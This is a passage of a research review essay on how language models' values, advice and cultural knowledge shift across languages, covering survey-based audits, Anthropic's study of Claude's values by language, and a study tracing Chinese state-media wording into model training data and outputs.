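When users didn't name their country, all three models gave more collectivist advice in the local languages than in English, although only Gemini's shift was clearly distinguishable from zero. Gemini's advice shifted slightly the other way when users did name their country. Most people don't mention their nationality when they ask for advice, so the comparison without country labels is closer to ordinary use.

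In that comparison, unlabelled Hindi prompts averaged 3.15, while the other seven translated languages each averaged between 3.90 and 4.10. English prompts from someone who claimed to be from India averaged 3.05, so the models seem to have treated writing in Hindi like a statement of where the user lives. They did not do this with Chinese, where adding the label lowered the average from 3.95 to 3.50.

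The judges' instructions named the user's country for every answer, so a judge might have rated the same sentence as more collectivist when told the user was Indian. Nigeria allows a partial check because the audit used English there, and the unlabelled prompt was identical to the American one. The two averages were 4.17 and 4.23, so the judges' expectations probably had little effect, at least on English answers.

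### The wrong survey questions

Jeripity Venkata also compared the scores with the World Values Survey and concluded that the models were 0.76 points more individualist than people in the same countries. The gap was widest in Nigeria, at 1.85 points. Japan was the only country where the models were more collectivist than the people, by 0.43 points. Jeripity Venkata attributed this to an outdated stereotype of the Japanese as group-minded.

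None of these figures is reliable, because the audit matched eight of the ten dilemmas with the wrong survey questions. The World Values Survey questionnaire gives the actual wording of the numbered questions.

| Dilemmas | What the audit took the question to measure | What the question asks about |
|---|---|---|
| Arranged marriage; unhappy marriage | Attitudes to divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good |
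| Parents' choice of degree; challenging a manager; questioning a doctor | Deference to authority | Confidence in the government |
| A wife's career | Gender roles | Confidence in universities |
| Eldest child abroad; reporting a relative | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives |
| Therapy against the family's wishes; religious event or career | Religion | Importance of religion in one's life |

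The country scores fit the questions in the right-hand column, which suggests that the audit did more than misprint the question numbers. A misprint alone might have left the results intact. On the supposed divorce question, South Korea scores 3.67, Germany 2.35 and the United States 2.10, which would make Koreans far more relaxed about divorce than Germans or Americans. On the supposed deference question, China is at the collectivist extreme and Mexico at the individualist one, as one might expect if the question is about trust in the government.

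The conversion to a five-point scale is also suspect. Japan scores exactly 5.00 on two questions, and the audit explains such values as averages at the end of the survey's answer scale. That would require every Japanese respondent to give the same extreme answer. More probably, the calculation rescaled the averages so that the lowest and highest countries marked the ends of the scale. A score of 5 would then mean only that Japan had the highest average, and subtracting it from a judge's rating of some advice would be meaningless.

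The survey does contain better questions for these dilemmas. It asks whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents, whether making one's parents proud has been a main goal in life, and how far divorce can be justified. Even these would be an imperfect standard for judging advice, because in nearly every dilemma the asker has already made clear what they want, and an adviser will usually start from there. For example, a Nigerian who tells a pollster that children must look after their parents might still tell a friend to take the job abroad.

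The comparisons between the four conditions don't use the survey, so they remain valid. But we can't tell from the audit whether Claude's shift towards collectivism in the local language brought its advice closer to what local people would say.

### Morals of the same fourteen stories

In *Lessons Without Borders?*, the literary scholars Wu and Piper (2026) asked both people and language models to read a story and state its moral. (This is Andrew Piper, not the Piper who wrote for The Argument.) Wu and Piper took Wikipedia plot summaries of 14 novels, one from each of 14 countries, including Egypt, Korea, Hungary and Brazil. They used software to translate every summary into the main languages of all 14 countries. For each of the 196 versions, they recruited three people online who were fluent in the language and lived in a matching region, and collected 588 morals, each from a different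 person.

GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and five smaller models read the same versions. The prompt told them to imagine being a native speaker who grew up in the country and to give a moral reflecting values widely accepted there, so they had explicit cues to the local culture as well as the language.

Wu and Piper compared morals using the cosine similarity of their text embeddings. They first tested whether translation had distorted the human answers. If the software removed nuance from a story, people who read the translation would write more similar morals than people who read the original. If it introduced errors, their morals would be less similar. They found no significant difference (p = 0.213). But only three people read each story in its original language, and the standard error was 0.021, about twice the size of the language effect the study later reported. The test could therefore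 easily have missed a translation effect large enough to matter.

People who wrote morals for the same story gave only slightly more similar answers when they wrote in the same language. The average similarity between two people's morals was 0.42 across different languages and 0.011 higher within the same language (p = 0.054). An appendix reports a difference of 0.010 with a p-value of 0.005, so the effect's size is fairly stable but its statistical significance is uncertain.

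The models' morals were much more alike across languages, with an average similarity of 0.68 for GPT-4o and 0.57 for Gemini. For the Egyptian novel, GPT-4o wrote in Arabic that "The pursuit of truth and inner freedom requires courage", and in Czech that "The search for truth and personal freedom may require courage". For the Korean novel, about a hen who dreams of flying, GPT-4o's Hungarian moral was "Selfless love and willingness to sacrifice matter more than survival" and its Japanese one was "Self-sacrifice can bring great love". These pairs aren't typical, because Wu and Piper chose them for their similarity. They also picked similar pairs of people's morals, and the closest pair they show for the Korean novel is about fate.

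The morals given for a Dutch detective novel show the ordinary range better. GPT-4o wrote 14, and 12 of them contain the word "justice". A Korean reader wrote "Sometimes not knowing is a remedy", and a Swedish reader wrote "Even a moral police can commit crimes to protect the one they love".

Wu and Piper's comparison doesn't establish their interpretation of the models' similarity as a loss of cultural diversity, because each human pair came from two different people, while one model wrote both morals in each model pair. A bilingual person who stated the moral once in Dutch and once in Korean would presumably repeat themselves too. Sharing a language added only 0.011 to the similarity between people, so almost all the variety the models lack is variety between individuals. A fairer test would measure how much more similar a model's morals are within one language than across languages, and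 compare that gap with the human one.

The study has firmer evidence that the models favour fewer values. GPT-4o and Gemini were used to label every moral with any of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, such as security, benevolence (care for those close to you), power and hedonism. The models' morals expressed common values like security and benevolence more often than people's did, and power, achievement and hedonism less often. By GPT-4o's labels, 36% of the human morals fitted none of the ten values, compared with 3% of the models' morals. By Gemini's, the figures were 5% and 0.1%. The two sets of labels differ so much on the human morals that the percentages mean little, but in both, people's morals fell outside the ten values more often than the models' did.

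Participants may use chatbots to write their answers, a problem that will affect any study that recruits people online. Wu and Piper replaced about 12% of the human morals because they looked like AI output. The writer of one discarded moral called letting go of a loved one "the greatest act of love", almost exactly as GPT-4o had put it. That person may have used a chatbot, or may just have used a familiar phrase. Discarding these morals could have exaggerated the difference between people and models, but the similarity results pointed the same way when Wu and Piper put them back.

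They also asked people in all 14 language groups to choose between pairs of morals for five of the stories. Readers slightly preferred morals written by people from their own region to those from elsewhere, but they liked GPT-4o's best. This is a difficulty for the local-match standard, under which an answer would score lower for differing from what local people write, even if they prefer it to their own.

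### Everyday norms in 90 societies

Wu and Piper had only three readers for each version of a story, too few to describe any one country. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) uses a survey of everyday behaviour that is large enough to do so. More than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). Each scenario combined one of 15 behaviours with one of 10 situations, such as arguing at a party or kissing in a public park. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, mostly in English, to estimate the average rating in each society. This tests what a model knows about a society's norms, which may differ from the norms it applies when it gives advice.

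For each scenario, they compared the estimates with the survey in two ways. The first was the ratio of the spreads between societies:

ratio = (standard deviation of the model's estimates) / (standard deviation of the survey averages)

The second was the correlation between estimates and averages, which shows whether the model gave higher estimates for societies with higher averages. Suppose the average ratings for arguing at a party in three countries are −1, 0 and +1. Estimates of −0.4, 0 and +0.4 would have a perfect correlation but a ratio of only 0.4. Estimates of +1, 0 and −1 would have a ratio of 1 but a correlation of −1, because they reverse the order of the countries.

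All four models understated the differences between societies, with average ratios between 0.43 and 0.49. The correlations were also low, from 0.23 to 0.33, so the models were poor at estimating where a given behavior is considered ruder. They were better at estimating which behaviors are considered rude within a given society, where their estimates correlated with the survey at 0.83 or more across the scenarios.

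The models did better on behaviours connected with love than with conflict. GPT-5's correlations averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.23 for shouting in anger and 0.16 for arguing. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that this is because people write more explicitly about cultural differences in what counts as vulgar. They call this provisional because they had only 15 behaviours to compare.

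They repeated the task in local languages for 16 societies and 30 scenarios, still naming the society.

| Model | Ratio, English | Ratio, local language | Correlation, English | Correlation, local language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.43 |

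Everything improved a little. In the local languages, Claude's estimates varied twice as much between societies, but it was only slightly better at identifying which societies were stricter. Someone who saw only the wider spread might have wrongly concluded that Claude's cultural knowledge had doubled.

In a further test, the researchers asked models about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages. They measured how much a model's estimated differences grew for each point of difference in the surveys. This figure rose in GPT-5.4 and Gemini when they switched from English to each country's own language, but not in GPT-5 or Claude. None of the changes was larger than its standard error, so even the two improvements may be due to chance. Using the local language can make a model distinguish more between countries without making it more accurate.

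When the prompt named no society, three of the models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. Claude's were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. But when the models' ratings were compared with people's actual averages, the United States ranked only between 4th and 24th closest of the 90 societies, depending on the model. The default ratings seem to reflect the models' estimates of American manners more than what Americans reported.

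### Civic and moral judgements by survey language

Eriksson and colleagues always named the society in their language tests, so their results don't show how language alone affects a model's answers. Vicario and colleagues tested language without naming a society. They took 13 questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart about whether something can be justified, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). They asked GPT-4o-mini each question ten times in every language the pollsters had used, with the wording from the official questionnaires. Where pollsters had used several languages in one country, the researchers weighted the model's answers by each language's share of the interviews.

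GPT-4o-mini's answers varied by language but did not preserve the differences between countries. They matched the surveys best for English-speaking and Western European countries. On average, the model's answers for Western countries and for the rest of the world were closer together than the survey answers were.

The model was stricter than people about cheating on taxes, dodging fares and taking bribes, and condemned nearly all of it in every language. Its answers on homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex clustered in the range typical of Western countries. The paper contradicts itself about how these answers compare with local opinion outside the West. It says in one place that the model was more restrictive, but its discussion implies the opposite. Western respondents are more accepting of these things, so answers in their range should be more permissive than local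 opinion in most other countries. On political violence, the model's answers varied more between countries than people's did. People everywhere mostly reject it, while the model often gave a middling score. Vicario and colleagues suspect that its answers depended on how serious it assumed the violence was.

So a single model can make the difference between languages too small on one subject and too large on another. Saying that GPT-4o-mini generally flattens cultural differences, or generally exaggerates them, would be wrong for some of the 13 questions.

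Part of the convergence also follows from the design. A model that sees only the language must give the same answers for every country that uses it, apart from random variation. The surveys used only Spanish in twelve Latin American countries and territories, so the model could not tell them apart. English accounted for 86% of the interviews in Kenya and 81% in Singapore, which pulls both countries' scores towards those of Britain and the United States regardless of the model's values. To find out how much convergence the design does not explain, one could average the human answers by language in the same way and compare the model with those averages.

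### Whose answers represent a language?

For Arabic, the result can depend on which country's answers the models are compared with. In the study of everyday norms, people in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire differently. None of the four models reproduced this difference in English or in Arabic, even though the prompt named the country.

The people in each sample may also be unrepresentative of their country. On average, 70% of the respondents in the norms survey were students, and the average age was 28. To check whether this explained the models' poor results, Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5 to estimate the ratings of university students. The correlation with the students' real answers was 0.30, compared with 0.28 for the original prompt, so the mismatch in population probably wasn't the main problem. Their samples agreed fairly well with representative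 surveys on three broader values, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.85 across countries. Still, a typical average in the survey came from only 54 people, and the researchers estimate that about a fifth of the variation between societies was sampling noise.

The World Values Survey aims for representative samples and interviews people at home, which avoids most of these problems but creates others. People may be less frank about casual sex or bribery with an interviewer than when typing to a chatbot. The latest completed wave ran from 2017 to 2022, so opinion on some subjects may have changed since.

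Even a perfect national average leaves out how much people disagree with each other. If a country's answers have an average μ and a standard deviation σ, and the model answers m, the average squared distance between the model's answer and a person's is

(μ − m)² + σ²

Suppose people's answers about divorce average 5 on the ten-point scale with a standard deviation of 3, and the model's answer is 6. The mean squared difference between the model's answer and people's answers is then 10, with 1 from the model's distance from the average and 9 from disagreement among the people. Changing the model's answer to 5 would meet the local-match standard but bring it hardly any closer to the person who asked. The morals people wrote for the 14 stories suggest this is common, since readers who shared a language disagreed nearly as much as readers who didn't.

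Countries surveyed in more than one language could help separate the effect of language from that of country. In the data that Vicario and colleagues used, 54% of the interviews in Ukraine were in Ukrainian and 46% in Russian, while in Kazakhstan 53% were in Kazakh and 47% in Russian. A researcher could compare the two groups of Ukrainians, then check whether a model's answers in the two languages differ in the same direction when both prompts name Ukraine. This would hold the country constant for both the people and the model, much as Barmettler did with the Swiss referendums. The two groups would still differ in region, age and schooling, so the researcher would need to adjust for those.

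## Values in real conversations with a deployed assistant

In all the studies so far, a researcher chose the questions. A chatbot's developer can also examine conversations people have already had with it and compare its answers across languages. Nobody has to translate "loyalty", because people ask in their own words, with their own details and often over several messages. The developer can also see what people want advice about, which may rarely be an arranged marriage or a friend on the run.

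The drawback is that people no longer ask the same question in each language. Suppose a model answers warmly in 80% of conversations about break-ups and 20% of those about business plans, whatever the language. If 70% of the Hindi conversations and 30% of the English ones concern break-ups, and the rest concern business plans, the model will be warm in 62% of the Hindi conversations and 38% of the English ones, even though the language itself has no effect on its warmth.

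People also ask in different ways. Someone who starts with a greeting and an apology for the trouble may get a gentler reply than someone who pastes in a document and types "comments?". Chatbot users also may not be typical speakers of their language. Anthropic has not offered its chatbot, Claude, in Russia or mainland China, so many people who write to it in Russian or Chinese probably live elsewhere.

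### How Anthropic reduced 339 values to four axes

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's values across models and languages*, a study of 309,815 Claude.ai conversations in which users gave Claude a subjective task, meaning one without a single right answer. The sample covered three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the site's 20 most common languages, with roughly 5,000 conversations for each pairing of model and language. The conversations took place over two weeks in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*.

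The list of values came from *Values in the Wild* (Huang, 2025), an earlier study of 700,000 conversations that used language models to identify 3,307 values in Claude's answers. "Helpfulness" and "professionalism" were among the most common. For the new study, the researchers grouped these values by hand into 339 broader ones. Claude then marked each of the 339 as present or absent in the assistant's replies in every conversation. The labels describe patterns in the text, and Anthropic does not claim that Claude holds the values as a person would.

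Each conversation was now a row of 339 yes-or-no labels, far too many to compare one by one. But some labels tend to appear together. An answer labelled "warm" is often also "encouraging" and "positive", and less often "rigorous" or "accurate". Dimensionality reduction uses such patterns to replace many labels with a few scores. In the most common version, a conversation's position on an axis is

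s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₃₉x₃₃₉

Each x is 1 if a label is present and 0 if it is not, and each w is that label's weight on the axis. The program finds the weights that spread the conversations out the most, then a second set that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. Suppose an axis gave "warm" and "encouraging" a weight of +1, "rigorous" and "accurate" a weight of −1, and every other label 0. An answer labeled warm, encouraging and accurate would score +1, and one labeled only rigorous and accurate would score −2.

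Anthropic kept four axes and named each after the labels at its two ends. On each axis, between 250 and 280 of the 339 labels contributed less than average, so a few dozen labels largely determine what the axis measures.

The researchers also adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. In the invented example, this means comparing Hindi and English conversations that are both about break-ups, and the 24-point gap disappears. The adjustment may still miss some differences in what people ask for, since a topic such as relationships could cover both a first date and a divorce. Anthropic also acknowledges that tone, style and hints about a user's age, job or region may influence the answers. *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026), by a product manager who works on multilingual software, therefore goes too far in taking the adjustment to mean that differences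 in what people ask for cannot explain the results. The adjustment could also remove too much. If a warm first reply makes the user friendlier, adjusting for that friendliness also removes some of Claude's warmth.

### Results by language

| Axis | Leaned furthest one way | Leaned furthest the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth or rigour | Warmth: Hindi and Arabic | Rigour: English and Russian |
| Candour or execution | Candour: Dutch | Execution: Indonesian |
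| Deference or caution | Deference: Arabic | Caution: English |
| Depth or brevity | Depth: English | Brevity: Arabic |

The languages differed most on two of the four axes, warmth versus rigour and candour versus execution. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude used more polite language and humour, and more often affirmed people's ideas and work. In English and Russian, it was more likely to challenge assumptions, correct details and ask for evidence. Its candour in Dutch included admitting mistakes. "Execution" means giving a more polished and confident answer that says less about uncertainty. English and Arabic were on opposite sides of all four axes.

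The Decoder reports that more warmth tended to come with less rigour, and more deference with less caution. It also reports that candour and execution could appear in the same conversation, as could depth and brevity, so those two axes are not true opposites. The Dutch answers were therefore not necessarily less useful for getting things done.

Anthropic ranks the languages in its text but gives figures only for the differences between models. Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.17 standard deviations towards warmth, and Opus 4.6 averaged 0.10 towards rigour. If the positions follow a bell curve, a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation would be warmer than a random Opus 4.6 one about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the models were the same. Anthropic calls these differences small relative to the variation between conversations. With about 15,000 conversations per language, even a gap of 0.03 standard deviations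 between two languages would be distinguishable from chance, though no user would notice it.

After the adjustments, the four axes together capture 15% of the remaining variation in the conversations' labels. Four axes would capture only about 1% (4 out of 339) if the labels were unrelated and varied equally. Some of the pattern may come from the labelling, because a model that has marked an answer "warm" may be more likely to mark it "encouraging" too. Any difference in how Claude weighs family against the law could lie in the 85% of the variation that the axes don't capture.

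The effect of a grouping such as model or language is a separate quantity from the 15%, so that figure doesn't mean that language explains 15% of Claude's values either. On the axis from deference to caution, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 averaged 0.14 and 0.09 standard deviations towards deference, and Opus 4.7 averaged 0.24 towards caution. The mean of their squares is 0.028, so the choice of model accounts for less than 3% of the variation on that axis.

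### Politeness that looks like warmth

Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under study, also assigned the labels. A Hindi speaker ordinarily addresses a stranger with the respectful *aap* for "you", and might add *-ji* to the stranger's name. English has no everyday equivalent. If Sonnet 4.6 treats these forms as warmth, it will rate Claude's Hindi answers as warmer than the English ones even when they contain the same advice. Anthropic's description of the Hindi and Arabic answers lists polite language first, but it also lists affirming people's ideas and work, which can change what someone believes about their business plan.

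One mislabelled value could also produce two apparent findings. "Accommodation" is among the strongest contributors to both deference and brevity. If Sonnet detected accommodation too readily in Arabic, Claude would seem both more deferential and briefer in that language.

According to The Decoder, Anthropic checked the labels by hand and tested the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but could not rule out some remaining bias. The translation test can show whether the model labels the same conversation differently when the language changes. It is a weaker test for politeness, because an English answer translated into Hindi may contain fewer Hindi courtesies than one Claude wrote in Hindi. Huang reports that human reviewers in the earlier study found the extracted values accurate 98.8% of the time, but an overall figure can be high even if accuracy is lower in one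 language.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) advises outside researchers to treat Claude's descriptions of conversations as interpretations, not objective measurements. If a question requires a judgement about every conversation, Claude will make one even with almost no evidence. In a hypothetical example, it infers that someone dislikes running because they asked for book recommendations. The values study reduced this risk by letting Claude mark a value as absent. But to protect users' privacy, the researchers in Anthropic's pilot of outside access received only summaries and counts. Under such an arrangement, an Arabic speaker could not reread the answers to check whether "deference" was a fair description.

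*Beyond Surface Cues* (Shrestha, 2026), an audit of 89,253 outputs from 12 models in English, French and Chinese, offers a way to test for the politeness problem. Translating the outputs made their original language much harder to identify, and masking names made it harder still. Anthropic could translate its Hindi and Russian answers into English, remove the greetings and honorifics, and have people label them without knowing the original language. Courtesies could not easily explain any difference in warmth that remained.

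### How Claude answers and what it recommends

We would learn little about Claude's views on loyalty or love even from perfectly accurate scores. In the case of the friend who stole from his employer, a warm answer might be, "You obviously care about him, and going to the police together may be the kindest thing you can do." A rigorous answer might explain that refusing to volunteer his whereabouts and lying to the police can have different legal consequences, then suggest seeing a lawyer before saying anything. The rigorous answer leaves more room to protect the friend than the warm one, which favours the law.

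This helps explain why Anthropic found systematic differences in real conversations while Piper found mostly similar advice in answers to 15 set questions. For example, Claude could tell every victim of domestic violence that the abuse wasn't her fault, but say so more gently in Hindi than in Russian.

However, deference can affect the advice itself. If one of the two brothers has already decided to take their father's house, a deferential answer might help him write the letter, while a cautious one might warn him that doing so could end his relationship with his brother. More deference in Arabic could also mean that Claude imposes fewer of its own assumptions in that language, because it goes along with what the user already believes. Since Anthropic labelled topics as well as values, it could compare what Claude recommends in each language in just the conversations about family disputes.

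The cause of the differences between languages is also unknown. Anthropic says it does not know which properties of its training data produce them, and suggests that both the amount and the kind of text may vary by language. Its three models also differ from one another on the same axes, probably in part because of choices the company made in training them. A lean towards warmth in Hindi therefore does not by itself show that Hindi texts are warmer.

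### Should the answers differ?

Anthropic's written principles for Claude name values such as warmth, caution and honesty, but don't specify how they should vary by language. Some of the variation may suit local conventions of conversation, and some may mean that Claude serves certain speakers less well than the company intended. In the company's example, a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker show Claude the same business plan, and one may come away with a higher opinion of it than the other. Anthropic thinks deciding how much Claude should vary would require weighing the views of each language's speakers.

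Piper argues for shared answers, at least on equality. She thinks a chatbot is right to answer that a daughter deserves higher education as much as a son does. In her view, people who disagree are free to train their own models, but she doesn't want to build a sexist one for them. Her example is a serious problem for the local-match standard, because a model that matched local opinion would repeat the town's view to a girl whose whole town would rather educate her brother, and she has the most to gain from hearing another view. Piper also values "a single shared reality" in which people everywhere can consult the same source instead of retreating into separate bubbles.

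Piper's argument is strongest where one answer is right, or at least where a wrong one would do serious harm. It gives much less reason for an Indonesian and an American to get the same advice about embarrassing an uncle at dinner. Piper accepts that no model is neutral and describes the shared outlook of the chatbots she tested as secular, Western and liberal. Asking for the same answer everywhere about manners or family duty could therefore spread one society's habits.

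One argument for local answers is that users can't see when a model's reasoning originated elsewhere. Naked Capitalism's *AI’s Fluency in Other Languages Hides a Western Worldview* (2026), which recounts the same Indonesian tests as Barkin's study, argues that flawless prose conceals this. A foreign adviser's accent can prompt people to make allowances, but the model's prose gives no such cue. hilaryan adds that making Claude as rigorous in every language as it is in English would also be a bias, arguably a worse one. She doesn't defend all the present variation, because some of it almost certainly reflects what text was available for training. She wants people in the affected places to decide which differences to keep.

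*Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) reviews both sides of a similar argument among medical researchers. Those who want consistency point out that a wrong answer about health can kill, so a Hindi speaker should not get a less accurate one. Others want answers adapted to each country, noting that guidelines and diets differ. In one case, a chatbot for Indian women lost marks on a benchmark because its food advice didn't match a list of fish sold in the United States.

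Bui and colleagues also surveyed 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States. Anthropologists favoured adaptation, while medical professionals and language-technology researchers were divided. None of these groups represents the people who ask Claude for advice in Hindi or Arabic. The review found no study of which approach leads to better outcomes for users.

The review distinguishes what a model tells people from how it says it, which would settle part of the disagreement about Claude. A Hindi answer can be gentler than a Russian one and still mention every flaw in a business plan. But Anthropic's axis from warmth to rigour mixes tone with content, since correcting details and asking for evidence are part of the content. A researcher could write a plan with ten deliberate mistakes, translate it, and count how many Claude points out in each language. If Claude found eight in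 both Russian and Hindi, the extra warmth would be a difference in tone, which both Piper and hilaryan could accept. Hindi speakers would be getting worse advice if it found eight in Russian but only five in Hindi.

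## Training text as a cause: corpus audits and retraining experiments

Anthropic doesn't know why Claude is warmer in Hindi than in Russian. To show that Hindi texts are the cause, a researcher would have to find more warmth in the Hindi part of the corpus than in the Russian part, show that Claude had absorbed it, and then train a model on different Hindi texts and see its answers change. Each step alone proves little. Warmth in the corpus may have no effect if other text outweighs it, and a model can recite a poem about revenge without recommending revenge. Retraining shows how a text can affect a model, but the same text may have affected the chatbots people use differently.

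Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) took all three steps for political questions in *State media control influences large language models*, a *Nature* paper with six studies, five about China and one comparing 37 other countries. Nobody seems to have done the same for questions about love, loyalty, bravery or conflict.

### Government wording in the corpus

Some articles in Chinese newspapers follow a government script. Waight and colleagues combined about 530,000 articles that an earlier analysis had identified as probably scripted with about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They called the combined set state-coordinated media. In their first study, they looked for the same wording in the 189 million Chinese documents of CulturaX, an open corpus built from Common Crawl.

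A document counted as a match if its five-word sequences had a cosine similarity of at least 0.2 with those of a state-coordinated article. To test this threshold, two assistants read pairs of documents that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying, either from each other or from a shared source, and the other judged that 95% did. In total, 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24% depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so excluding those sites would leave most of the matching documents in the corpus.

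The paper also reports 41 times as many pages sharing some wording with state media as pages from Chinese Wikipedia. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the first group can come from anywhere on the web, while the second comes from a single site. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, the ratio fell to about 12, which is still large.

The audit shows that state-coordinated wording is common in a corpus of the kind developers use. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their corpora, so the audit can't show what they trained on. Most matching pages share only some passages with a state-coordinated article and may otherwise be about something else.

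The second study therefore looked for traces of the text in commercial models. The researchers picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from other Chinese web pages, gave each model the first ten words, and compared its continuation with the real one:

distance = (single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other) / (length of the longer text)

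An exact copy scores 0, and anything below 0.4 counted as memorised. Three GPT and two Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as many as they completed of common phrases from the rest of the corpus.

A model might complete a cliché correctly just because the phrase has only one natural ending. The researchers checked for this by counting the different ways CulturaX pages continued each opening. Only one continuation appeared for 44% of the ordinary phrases and 6% of the state-coordinated ones, so the state-coordinated endings should have been harder to guess.

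They also tested the five models on three-sentence passages from 6,499 articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day. Between them, the models reproduced 37 different passages. That is a tiny fraction, but it's hard to explain unless the passages were in the training data. Many of the passages are purely factual or ceremonial, such as a notice of an interest rate cut and a message of condolence after a plane fire in Moscow, so a model that can reproduce them doesn't necessarily express the government's opinions.

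### Retraining a model on scripted news

To test whether such text changes a model's opinions, the researchers took Llama 2 13B, an open model from 2023 trained on very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining separately on three sets of Chinese text, producing three versions. The first set was scripted news. The second was unscripted news from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted articles by topic, year and length. The third was ordinary CulturaX pages of similar length, with state-coordinated wording excluded. The researchers then gave every version the same post-training, mostly in English, so that it could answer questions.

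The researchers asked each version, in Chinese, 144 questions about China. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the answer from the same model without the extra Chinese text. If the text made no difference, this would happen about half the time. After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, each up to 512 tokens long, it happened nearly 80% of the time. The model answered that China was an autocracy before the extra training, and that it was a democratic country after training on 64,000 examples of scripted news.

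The comparison with the other two versions makes this experiment persuasive. Their answers also became more favourable, so some of the effect comes from training on Chinese text of almost any kind. But scripted news had the strongest effect, even compared with unscripted news on similar topics, so subject matter alone can't explain it. The difference does not appear on every question; when asked whether local elections in China are fair, the version trained on scripted news and the one trained on ordinary pages both answered that they are.

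The 80% figure measures how often an answer was more favourable, so even a slight change in tone could count. When GPT-4o instead rated separately whether each answer reflected well on China, scripted news again had the largest effect.

It is less clear how well the experiment represents commercial training. The researchers trained the model on the scripted news after all its other pretraining text, and later examples tend to influence a model more than earlier ones. In commercial training data, such text is scattered among trillions of other words. The effect also weakened when the researchers translated the post-training examples into Chinese. They obtained similar results with Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024, but both models are small and old by current standards. The paper lists only the second, fourth and sixth studies as repeated with the newest models, so the retraining results still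 come from these two older ones.

The most direct test would be to remove state-coordinated text from a large corpus and train a new model without it. Waight and colleagues considered training many models from scratch on different mixes of text but judged it too expensive.

### Signs of the same effect in commercial chatbots

The retrained model's answers changed most in Chinese. They changed less in Japanese and less still in Korean, which share some characters or tokens with Chinese, and they also changed somewhat in English. If commercial models had learned from similar text, they should also be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English.

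The fourth study tested this preregistered prediction. The researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translated the answers so that raters could compare them in one language without knowing which came from the Chinese prompt. On 70 questions about China, nine raters judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time. On 191 questions about other subjects, they did so 52.8% of the time, close to chance. When a model judged the answers instead, the figure for the China questions was 68.8% for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus.

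Some of the models also gave more favorable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese. This fits the state media explanation, assuming that Chinese state media cover those governments favorably, but it would also fit if many Chinese people think better of them than English speakers do.

The same ambiguity affects the result for China. Chinese text may favour the government because its writers mean what they say, because they are afraid to criticise it, or because censors have deleted the criticism. The ordinary pages in the retraining experiment also made answers more favourable, so text that nobody scripted could account for much of the gap in commercial models. The first four studies are good evidence that Chinese text contributes to the gap and fair evidence that government scripts do, but they don't show how much of the gap comes from the scripts.

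In the fifth study, the researchers replaced their own questions with 822 real ones from WildChat and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The models again favoured Xi and the Party more in Chinese, so the result doesn't depend on how the researchers worded their questions. However, the researchers' figures from a hand-checked sample imply that only about 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in WildChat concern Chinese politics. Nearly half of the political conversations in the sample were requests to write something, such as a school essay.

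The sixth study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of its national language's speakers. The less free a country's press, the more often GPT and Claude models gave a more favourable answer about its government in the national language than in English. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article by the same researchers, reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5, so it isn't limited to the older models in the paper.

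This last study found a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from the others in many ways. When the researchers asked about China and the United States in the same 37 languages, the pattern disappeared, so the models aren't just more positive about everything in those languages. But the researchers had no scripted articles to trace in these countries, and they did not retrain a model on Turkmen or Vietnamese news. They therefore can't separate the effect of state control of the media from the effect of opinions that people in those countries hold anyway.

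### Why love and bravery are harder to trace

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it produces a large amount of a particular kind of text, phrases its main ideas consistently, and uses a language that is scarce in training data and spoken mostly in one country. They found signs of a similar influence from public health bodies, whose vaccination schedules differ by country. Unlike a vaccination schedule, the question of whether to marry against your parents' wishes has no official answer, and Chinese speakers disagree about it in novels, songs, forum posts and letters to magazines.

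That leaves few distinctive phrases to look for. Someone could check whether a model completes the Chinese saying about taking a knife in the ribs for a friend, but nearly every Chinese speaker knows it, so a correct completion wouldn't show which texts the model had learned it from. It also wouldn't show whether the model would tell anyone to follow the advice.

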